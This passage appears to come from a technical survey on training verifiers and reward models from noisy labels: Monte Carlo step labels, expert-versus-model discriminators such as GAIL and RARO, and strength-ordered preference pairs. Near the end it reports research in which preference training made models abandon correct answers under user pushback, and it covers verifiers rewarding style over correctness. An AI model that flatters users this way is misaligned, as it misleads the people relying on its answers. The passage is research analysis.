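| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
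| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

The F1 here is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall for one of the two classes of step, not the ProcessBench score.

About a third or more of the labels are wrong for every completer, and the largest model does no better than the smallest. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that neither class makes up more than about 59% of the test steps. Giving every step the more common label would therefore be right 50% to 59% of the time, which is not far below the Monte Carlo labels' accuracy of 61% to 67%.

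We can also infer from the figures which errors each completer makes. Xie and colleagues tested a correction that discards a success if the completer reached the answer by explicitly retracting the step. This can only change labels from 1 to 0, yet the figures imply that it increased the number of right labels in the class that F1 measures, so that class must be the wrong steps.

On this reading, wrong steps that the smallest completer correctly labeled 0 make up 40% of the test set, and correct steps that it labeled 1 make up 26%. For the largest completer, the shares are 22% and 41%. Their accuracy is similar because the smaller model rejects more correct steps, while the larger one accepts more wrong ones. Qwen also trained the two models differently, so size may not fully explain this difference.

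Discarding the repaired successes raised accuracy for all seven completers, in one case from 0.610 to 0.710. False positives were therefore a substantial part of the noise. Xie and colleagues handle the remaining errors by relabeling iteratively during training.

The noise in Monte Carlo labels is therefore two-sided, and the one-sided model in the previous section does not describe it.

### Training verifiers on different labels

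Errors in labels need not carry over to the verifier in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of labels. Two sets came from Monte Carlo labeling, the *Math-Shepherd* data and a larger set that the team built. For the third, a general model with 72 billion parameters directly judged each step of the solutions in the team's set. The fourth was PRM800K, which humans labeled.

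| Training labels | Examples | Average ProcessBench F1 | Average best-of-8 accuracy | OlympiadBench: correct solutions passed | OlympiadBench: errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Model judge (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

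On ProcessBench, the human labels produced the best verifier despite having the fewest examples, and their advantage came from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the human labels, as one would expect on problems where the completer seldom fails.

The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the model judge's labels is the most controlled, because both sets cover the same 860,000 solutions. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels passed 91.2% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 41.3% on OlympiadBench. The verifier trained on the judge's labels passed 99.0% and 97.1%. Both verifiers started from the same model and saw the same solutions in training, so the difficulty of judging olympiad solutions cannot explain the difference between them.

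A stricter cut-off can't explain it either, because the Monte Carlo verifier passed fewer correct solutions on OlympiadBench and also located fewer errors. ProcessBench gives credit only for identifying the exact step, so a verifier that rejects a correct step before the real error misses that error too. False-negative labels could therefore lower both numbers, though Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors were missed this way.

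### Why the order reverses on best-of-8

When the verifiers had to choose among eight answers, the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels scored highest, followed by those trained on the judge's labels and the human labels. Scores are averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the answers came from the same Qwen model the verifiers were trained from. The best of the four verifiers beat the worst by only 1.6 points, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of them. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

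Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that best-of-8 checks only the final answer. The model that wrote the candidates often reached a correct answer through flawed steps, especially on hard problems, and a verifier that rightly gives such a solution a low score can lose credit. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. The verifier trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, averaged over the four sources of problems, while the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located it in 3.8%. Ding and colleagues make the related point that Monte Carlo labels suit a test of choosing the best final answer because the labels themselves come from final answers.

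How the step scores are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them in this comparison. Monte Carlo scores are successive forecasts of the same final result, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account, so multiplying them counts early doubts again. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. In a further test, using only the last score worked better than multiplying for the Monte Carlo verifiers and worse for those trained on human or judge labels.

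Wang and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that, on MATH problems, a verifier trained on their labels chose better answers than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to a mismatch between the solutions in PRM800K, which came from GPT-4, and the Llama solutions in their test. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that their verifier also did better because choosing answers depends on accurate forecasts and much less on finding errors.

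### Two Monte Carlo verifiers that fail in opposite ways

On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd* data rarely rejected any solution, while the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels rejected most of the correct ones.

This result is the opposite of what a simple account of label noise predicts. The *Math-Shepherd* completer was an older and weaker model, so it should have failed more often from correct steps, and the resulting zero labels should have trained the verifier to reject too much. Its training problems, from GSM8K and MATH, may have been easy enough to limit such failures, or a verifier trained on those problems may give high scores by default to the fluent solutions that newer models write for olympiad questions. The experiment does not test either explanation, but it shows that a weak completer does not always produce a harsh verifier.

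Zhang and colleagues take the higher F1 of their own Monte Carlo set as evidence that more data helps. But the two sets also differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the completers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. In a preliminary trial, they trained a verifier on six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, several times as many examples. Its average F1 was 40.2, practically the same as with 860,000 examples, and it passed only 28.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. This fits the argument that more data of the same kind does not remove a bias in the labels, although the larger set in this trial may also have differed in composition from the set of 860,000.

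The human labels' lead is also hard to attribute to a single cause. PRM800K has different problems and solution writers, and its annotators looked for the first bad step, much as the ProcessBench annotators did, which may help a verifier on that benchmark. Its smaller size and restriction to MATH problems should have been a handicap, which makes the result on olympiad problems more impressive. Even the comparison on identical solutions changes both the labeling method and the model, since the judge was a different model from the completers. It shows that better labels were available for the same solutions, but not how much of the improvement came from reading the steps rather than using a stronger model.

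An experiment to isolate the effect of a weak completer would have to change the completer while keeping the solutions, the starting model and the training method fixed. It would also need human labels on a sample of the steps to measure how many false zeros and false ones each completer adds, and how many of them the trained verifier repeats.

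## Verifiers trained to tell expert answers from model answers

Monte Carlo labels need an answer key, which many tasks, such as writing a report or a poem, don't have. Developers may still have good expert-written answers, and they can sample as many answers as they like from the model they want to improve. They can then label by authorship, giving every expert answer a 1 and every model answer a 0, even if the model's answer is right.

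If every model answer is labeled 0, for incorrect, the share of zeros that are false equals the model's accuracy. For example, if 30% of the model's answers are correct, 30% of the zeros are false.

### Origins in imitation learning

The rule comes from robotics and control. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) studied how a policy can learn a task from a fixed set of expert recordings and no reward. Their method, GAIL, alternates between training two networks. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The policy then takes a small step toward behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the cycle repeats with new recordings of the policy. On the harder simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

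GAIL trains a policy to imitate an expert. Ho and Ermon show that with an ideal discriminator, the method minimizes a distance between the expert's behavior and the policy's that is zero only when the two match. The discriminator has to indicate how the policy should change next. A verifier's task is harder because it must also distinguish good work from bad when the policy wrote both.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. The "expert" is a stronger model whose text is available but whose internal probabilities are not. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an extra output for the score, and the student trains on that score.

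### The highest score a correct answer can get

Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of expert and model answers. Let p_E(x) be the probability that an expert gives answer x to a question, and p_U(x) the probability that the model does. The best score is again the share of ones among identical examples, which for answer x is

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_U(x))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced this kind of two-network training in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They proved the formula by noting that a log D + b log(1 − D) is largest at D = a/(a + b).

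Now suppose that the experts are always right, that a share α of the model's answers is correct, and that these correct answers look just like the experts'. For a correct answer, p_U(x) is then at least α · p_E(x). It is larger if the model also writes wrong answers that the verifier cannot distinguish from x. Substituting this into the formula gives

D(x) ≤ 1 / (1 + α)

With equal numbers of expert and model answers in the training data, a correct answer can score at most 0.83 if the model is right 20% of the time, and 0.56 if it is right 80% of the time. Using more model answers than expert ones lowers this limit. With eight model answers for each expert answer, the limit is 1/(1 + 8α), where α is the fraction of model answers that are correct. That gives 0.38 for the model that is right 20% of the time and 0.14 for the one that is right 80% of the time.

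In this idealized case the damage is limited. The quantity 1/(1 + α) is the labeling rate, the share of correct answers in the training set that are labeled 1. It is the same for every correct answer, so the selected completely at random (SCAR) assumption holds and the scores keep their order. A wrong answer that no expert would write scores 0.

Once the policy matches the expert exactly, D is one half for every answer that either of them gives. Goodfellow and colleagues treat this as the goal, because the generator reproduces the data perfectly. But a verifier's training set then contains no wrong answers, because neither source gives any. The formula gives 0/0 for a wrong answer, so the verifier's scores for another model's mistakes could be almost anything.

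### Authorship as a shortcut

Correct model answers often don't look like expert ones. A model may explain more or use different notation or formatting. Suppose a correct answer has a form that experts use 1% of the time and the model uses 40% of the time. The best possible discriminator scores that answer 0.01/0.41, or about 0.02. More training would not raise the score, because 0.02 is the right estimate of the chance that an expert wrote the answer.

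A verifier that cannot check the mathematics can make worse mistakes. If 95% of expert answers and 5% of model answers are terse, it can score every terse answer 0.95 and every wordy one 0.05, which ranks a wrong terse answer far above a correct wordy one. In the terms of the earlier analysis, the labeling rate now depends on style, which is unrelated to correctness.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts policy solutions as positives when their answers match the expert's, and adds expert solutions with inserted errors to the negatives. Both the expert's and the policy's styles therefore appear among the positives and the negatives. When the resulting critic chose among 16 solutions, it beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the relabeling. The method also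 requires final answers that a program can compare with the expert's, so it would not work for tasks such as writing a poem.

### How the problem grows as the policy improves

The table assumes that there are as many expert answers as model answers and that correct answers differ only in style. The last column gives the average cross-entropy loss of a verifier that judges correctness perfectly and ignores style. A verifier that recognized authorship perfectly would have a loss of zero.

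| Share of model answers that are correct | Highest score for a correct answer if style gives nothing away | Loss of a verifier that judges only correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

As the policy improves, training rewards a verifier more for learning to tell who wrote an answer. When the policy is almost always wrong, labeling all its answers 0 produces few false labels, and learning style as well as correctness lowers the verifier's loss only a little. But if the policy is right 80% of the time, most of those labels are false, and the verifier can remove a loss of 0.62 by learning who wrote each answer.

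A verifier trained on accurate labels can still be poor at judging correctness. If every expert answer in the training set is right and every model answer is wrong, a verifier that learned only to tell their styles apart would fit the data perfectly. Developers can test for this by having the verifier score expert answers with an inserted error, or the rare model answers that are correct.

The rule can make the verifier rank wrong answers above correct ones if the model becomes more accurate than the expert. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and their answers otherwise look alike. The ideal discriminator then scores a correct answer 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 0.47, and a wrong one 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67. The wrong answer scores higher because it is more likely to have come from the expert.

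### The argument that model answers are a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the rule is mistaken in principle. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier, with the expert's behavior as its positives and the agent's as its negatives.
2. In most imitation problems, the goal is to complete the task and not merely to resemble the expert.
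3. The expert's demonstrations should therefore count as examples of success, and the negatives should be failures.
4. An improving agent sometimes succeeds, so its behavior is a mixture of successes and failures.
5. Nobody has recorded which of its attempts succeeded.

They conclude that the agent's behavior is unlabeled data, and they blame the old rule of labeling it negative for a known weakness of GAIL. As the agent comes to behave like the expert, the discriminator can tell them apart only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a robot's camera images.

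Xu and Denil's claim that the goal is success matters most, because if the goal were resemblance to the expert, a 0 on a correct model answer would be a true label, recording that the model wrote it. Ho and Ermon describe their goal as imitation, but they measured their policies by each task's cost function, which scores a humanoid on how well it walks, whether or not it walks like the expert. The later language-model papers also report accuracy or judged quality. Researchers in this field evaluate their systems as if the goal were success, which supports Xu and Denil.

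For a math problem, being correct is clearly different from resembling an expert's answer. The difference is less clear for a poem, because the line breaks and word choice that reveal a human author may also make the poem good. If nobody can define quality separately, resemblance to expert work may be the best available evidence of it. Labeling every model poem 0 would still be too harsh, since some may be as good as the expert's, but no one could say exactly which features the verifier should ignore.

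The assumption that expert work is successful can also be false. It was safe in Xu and Denil's experiments because they trained their experts on the true reward for each task. It is less safe for sources such as highly upvoted answers on a question-and-answer website.

Treating the model's answers as unlabeled does not identify which of them are correct. Xu and Denil acknowledge that, under their objective, the classifier's built-in tendencies determine which answers it treats as correct. If correct model answers look unlike expert ones, the classifier may still group them with the failures. A later section covers their remedy, a non-negative positive-unlabeled estimator, along with the other corrections.

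### Comparing two answers and allowing a tie

*Escaping the Verifier*, presented at ICML 2026, keeps the contest between expert and policy but changes the critic's task. Its method, RARO, uses reinforcement learning to train one language model jointly as a policy that answers questions and a critic that reasons about answers before giving a verdict.

In the first design, the critic saw one answer and had to decide whether the expert or the policy wrote it. The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, and the policy received 1 whenever the critic attributed its answer to the expert. This setup became unstable as the policy approached the expert, because the critic had no second answer for comparison. Against a perfect policy, the critic could only guess, so the policy's reward would be random.

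RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. A pairwise format does not by itself stop a verifier from learning to recognize who wrote an answer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) proves that when a discriminator scores each answer separately and trains on the difference between the two scores, its best score is log(p_E/p_U) plus a constant for each question. This is the same ratio as in the formula for D, on a different scale. RARO's critic instead reads both answers together and can check one against the other.

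The critic may also declare a tie. For math problems, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. The critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0 for picking the policy's, so a tie is its best choice whenever its chance of identifying the expert is below 55%. If the policy's answer is as good as the expert's and looks the same, the policy now gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

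*Escaping the Verifier* tests the method on Countdown, DeepMath (a collection of math problems), and poetry. In Countdown, the solver combines four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. The third column of the table gives the best comparison method for each task. These methods also learn from expert answers without an answer checker.

| Task and model size | RARO | Best comparison method | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
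|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 41.3% | 37.7% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 49.1% | 43.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion: wins against the expert's poem | 25.0% | 5.9% | None available |

GPT-5 judged the poems, and the expert poems came from the Poetry Foundation's collection. RARO almost matched training with the answer checker on Countdown but scored 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath. One comparison method repeatedly trained the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own, whether or not its own was correct. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model scored at most 36.9% on DeepMath, below the 42.3% of the fine-tuned model it started from.

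The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie verdict and to 36.9% without the pairwise comparison. With the full method, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties after some 150 training steps. The model solved about 17 fewer of the 635 test problems without the tie verdict, and each accuracy figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the evidence that the tie verdict helps is modest. The evidence for pairwise comparison is somewhat stronger, because removing it also made the policy's reward vary much more during training.

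The tie verdict is useful only if the critic can reason before giving it. When the critic had to give verdicts without reasoning first, it returned a tie every time. The policy then got the same reward for every answer and stopped learning, and accuracy fell to 35.9%.

### What the tie verdict leaves unsolved

Declaring a tie benefits the critic only when it can't identify the expert's answer. If the policy's answer is correct but recognizably written by a model, the critic receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it chooses the expert's answer and the policy receives nothing. RARO's rewards therefore handle correct answers that look the same as the expert's, but they still encourage the critic to use clues to authorship.

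The math experiments gave the critic few such clues. It saw only final answers, such as an arithmetic expression or the value of an integral, without the policy's reasoning. It was also instructed to pick the correct answer, although it was rewarded for picking the expert's. Checking the math was therefore probably the easiest way to earn the reward.

Another result suggests that the critic learned more than how to identify an answer's author. The researchers ran knockout tournaments in which the critic compared pairs of the policy's own answers. Choosing among 16 answers this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The policy wrote every candidate, so the critic could not succeed by identifying the author, although it could still have favored answers that looked more like an expert's.

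Poetry is a harder test because the critic reads the whole poem. The rewards of both the critic and the policy oscillated during training. The score on held-out prompts also oscillated, but rose overall. A tie earned the critic only 0.5, the same as a random guess, so any clue to authorship, however slight, made picking a winner a better choice than a tie. *Escaping the Verifier* does not test whether this incentive contributed to the oscillation, and it leaves open whether some of the oscillation reflected real differences between equally valid styles.

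Training can also become unstable if the critic trains only on the policy's latest answers, because the policy can return to an old trick that the critic no longer detects. RARO therefore draws half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any single part of the method.

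Ma and colleagues tested a similar remedy on general chat, with GPT-5 Chat as the expert. They trained two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and drew half of each discriminator batch from recent but not current student answers. This improved the students' results by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on current answers alone. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% once during training, compared with six times without the older answers.

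Older answers may also help because an earlier version of the policy is usually right less often, so its answers make more accurate negatives. Neither paper examines this. If the current policy is right 60% of the time and the stored answers 30%, mixing them equally reduces the share of correct answers among the negatives from 60% to 45%, though training still penalizes the model for those correct answers.

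## Preferring a stronger model's answer to a weaker one's

A developer who labels every answer from a weak model 0 is claiming that each one is wrong. If a stronger model has answered the same questions, the developer can instead claim only that the weak model's answer is worse than the stronger model's. That can be true even if both answers are correct, for instance because the stronger model's answer explains more. The developer records this claim as a preference pair, which holds a question, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. This rule always ranks one answer above the other, whereas RARO's critic can declare a tie.

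### How often the pairs are right

Suppose the stronger model is right 70% of the time and the weaker one 40%, independently of each other. Labeling all the weak model's answers 0 makes 40% of those labels false negatives. Pairing the answers gives a different picture:

| Chosen answer (stronger model) | Rejected answer (weaker model) | Share of pairs | Order by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 42% | Correct |
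| Wrong | Right | 12% | Reversed |
| Right | Right | 28% | No information |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | No information |

46% of the pairs carry no information about correctness, and in 78% of the rest the correct answer is preferred. As a share of all pairs, correctly ordered pairs exceed reversed ones by 30 percentage points, which is exactly the accuracy gap between the models. The two differences are equal even if the models' results aren't independent. For example, if the stronger model solves every problem the weaker one solves, 30% of the pairs are correctly ordered, none are reversed and 70% carry no information.

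Pairs also behave differently from absolute labels as models improve. If the stronger model is 95% accurate and the weaker one 90%, absolute labeling marks all of the weaker model's answers as wrong, although 90% of them are correct. If the two models' errors are independent, only the preferred answer is correct in 9.5% of pairs, and only the rejected answer is correct in 4.5%. In the other 86%, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so the preference doesn't reflect a difference in correctness.

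A reward model can learn from pairs through the loss

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c and r_r are its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so a correct answer from the weak model can keep a high score as long as the other answer scores higher. If correctness were the only thing the verifier could detect, the loss in the 70%/40% example would be lowest with correct answers 1.25 points above wrong ones. The reversed pairs would shrink the gap without changing its direction.

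However, adding the same number to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural cut-off between right and wrong answers. A verifier trained this way can be used to choose among answers in best-of-N, but classifying an answer as wrong requires other information.

### Training a policy directly on pairs

Most experiments with such pairs skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy itself. DPO compares the policy with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model, and gives each answer y to a question x an implicit reward:

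r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answer, and β is a constant that scales the reward. DPO puts these rewards into the pairwise loss above, so training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches the policy to imitate the chosen answer, which is a bad idea if the policy can already give a better one.

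### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality (the "delta") between two answers, even when it is already better than both. They first tested this on a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

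The second experiment tested general quality by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model on 50,000 prompts. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but none of the chosen answers was better than what the model could already write.

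For a full-scale test, they started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Its usual preference data consists of answers from much larger models, ranked by GPT-4o. They replaced this data with about 265,000 pairs of answers from two small models of the same family. The larger of the two always wrote the chosen answer.

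| Preference pairs | Average score of the chosen model | Average score of the rejected model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, ranked by GPT-4o | Larger models | Larger models | 63.0 |

Training on answers from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on the original data. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen answers helped only if they came from a model stronger than Tülu. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs of answers from the 3B and 1.5B models, it preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its choices gave a similar average score, 62.9.

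Preferring answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion one left Tülu worse than before, possibly because the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own and DPO made it less likely to write them. The rule also fails on any quality in which the larger model is worse. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into giving unsafe answers) than Qwen 1.5B, and the pairs that gave the best benchmark average reduced Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 pairs also reduced it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

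### What the theorem assumes

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Inputs are vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and each input's true label depends on which side of a plane through the origin it falls. Two teacher classifiers label the same inputs, and a student classifier learns to prefer the more accurate teacher's labels.

Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameter vector and the true one, so that a higher α means higher accuracy. On average, each training step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, scaled to equal length. The part of this difference that points toward the truth is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate. The remainder comes from the teachers' errors. The student can improve if

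(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · N

where α_0 is the student's own cosine and N measures how far the remainder reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions and teachers whose errors point in random directions, N is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to meet the condition.

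The gain in that example is tiny, though. If all the errors are exactly unrelated, the same formulas give a best possible accuracy of about 80.2%. With too much training, the student's vector approaches the difference between the teachers' vectors, which is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The student does well because it starts out accurate and training stops early enough. A verifier may also start from a capable language model, but its initial scores may not reflect correctness, so it depends more on the training pairs.

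The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful for language models. Two models from one family probably share tendencies, and the student may share them too.

### The same idea on reasoning problems

Lee, Zhou and colleagues extended the experiments to models that write long chains of reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta* (April 2026). They trained Nemotron-8B on 16,500 math problems with two sets of answer pairs. In the weak set, s1-7B wrote the chosen answer and s1-3B the rejected one, and nobody checked either. In the strong set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers, and a checker had found the chosen one correct and the rejected one incorrect.

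DPO on the two sets improved Nemotron's math results by similar amounts. Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but hurt when they came from s1-7B.

The s1 models solve 80% and 61% of problems on the MATH benchmark. If they did equally well on the training problems, and independently, 31% of the weak pairs would be in the correct order, 12% would be reversed, and 57% would contain two right answers or two wrong ones. In the strong set, every pair is in the correct order unless the checker erred. The two sets gave similar results, which suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than preferring right answers to wrong ones.

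Lee and colleagues tested this with answers from a single model, Nemotron-4B, to 3,500 problems. They built pairs from all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Training on these pairs raised Nemotron-8B's math score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. The gain was largest when a correct answer was ranked above an incorrect one and smallest when both answers were incorrect. The score rose even when the incorrect answer was ranked above the correct one.

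They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This doesn't fully explain the result for reversed pairs, because wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average. In any case, a higher benchmark score after DPO is weak evidence that the pairs taught a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, since reversed pairs can raise it too.

*Decomposing the Delta* also separates the difference in ability between two generators from the difference in quality within one pair. To vary the ability gap, Lee and colleagues kept s1-3B as the rejected model and took the chosen answers from increasingly strong models. Math results hardly changed, but science and code results improved as the gap widened. To measure the quality gap, they had another model rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including "step coherence", or whether each step follows validly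 from the one before. On average, s1-7B's answers scored 0.96 points higher than s1-3B's on step coherence, and s1-32B's scored about 2 points higher than s1-3B's.

Selecting individual pairs by these ratings made training more efficient. Among the pairs that prefer s1-32B's answer to s1-3B's, the 5,000 with the largest rating gaps did about as well as all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by. Validity of steps is close to what a process reward model should judge, so this is the most encouraging result here for verifiers. But the selection requires a model to read and rate the answers, which the size rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

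### Why a verifier might learn something else

All these experiments train a policy and test the answers it writes. A policy that picks up an irrelevant habit from the stronger model, such as using bullet points, may still solve just as many math problems, but a verifier that learns to reward bullet points will choose worse answers.

A verifier trained on such pairs risks learning to identify which model wrote an answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, note that if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is log(p_C/p_R), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write the answer. A discriminator would use this same score to tell which of the two models wrote it.

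Return to the models that are right 70% and 40% of the time, and suppose the stronger one uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 20%, whether or not the answer is right. If the verifier can detect only correctness and bullet points, its best scores are:

| Answer | Share of the stronger model's answers | Share of the weaker model's answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with bullet points | 56% | 8% | 1.95 |
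| Wrong, with bullet points | 24% | 12% | 0.69 |
| Right, without bullet points | 14% | 32% | −0.83 |
| Wrong, without bullet points | 6% | 48% | −2.08 |

The verifier scores a wrong answer with bullet points above a right answer without them, and training on more pairs from the same two models would not change that. Among answers in the same style, it still ranks right answers above wrong ones. How much this hurts best-of-N selection therefore depends on how much the candidates differ in style.

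Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a general formula for how well a single feature predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the two models show the feature at rates p_c and p_r, independently, and ties count as coin flips, the accuracy is

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

In the example, bullet points predict the label 80% of the time, while correctness predicts it only 65% of the time. A verifier can therefore reduce its loss more by relying on bullet points than by judging correctness.

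Real pairs contain clues this strong. For two pairs of models, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, of answers to GSM8K problems. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair and 100% for the other. The features did not include length, which is often another clue. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. But in Geng and colleagues' best-performing dataset, the chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 776), perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A verifier could therefore learn to favor long or short answers, depending on the models.

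### Signs of the problem in trained policies

Curci and colleagues also dispute that pairs from just two models are as good as pairs ranked by a judge. They trained four small models with DPO and measured the change in their average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The second column averages results over five pairs of generators.

| Model trained | One pair of generators, larger model preferred | Nine generators, ranked by benchmark scores | Many generators, answers ranked by a judge |
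|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

During training, DPO's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer higher about 27 percentage points more often with single-pair data than with judged data. So the policies easily separated the two generators' answers but gained little from it. Because the implicit reward scores answers, this is the closest these experiments come to examining a verifier. Using nine generators helped three of the four models, as one would expect if mixing generators makes style a less reliable clue.

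These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data with two different starting models. The two papers used different generators, starting models and prompts, so the cause is unclear. Style may not account for the whole shortfall, because the judged data in the table also contain different answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, combines strength-ordered pairs with pairs ranked by a GPT model and reports that their benefits are complementary.

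Training on strength-ordered pairs can also give a model a trait that hardly appears in them. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the strength-ordered pairs, with Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B, produced a rate of 35%, and reversing those pairs produced 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller model. The full DPO dataset had only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly, so reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem.

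### Evidence from reward models

There is little direct evidence on verifiers trained this way. The most relevant experiment is an early one by Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. They generated answers with LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt gives the better answer. They filtered the resulting pairs down to about 13,000 and trained a reward model on them with the pairwise loss. They then tested how often it agreed with people about which of two chat responses was more helpful.

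| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 59.4% |
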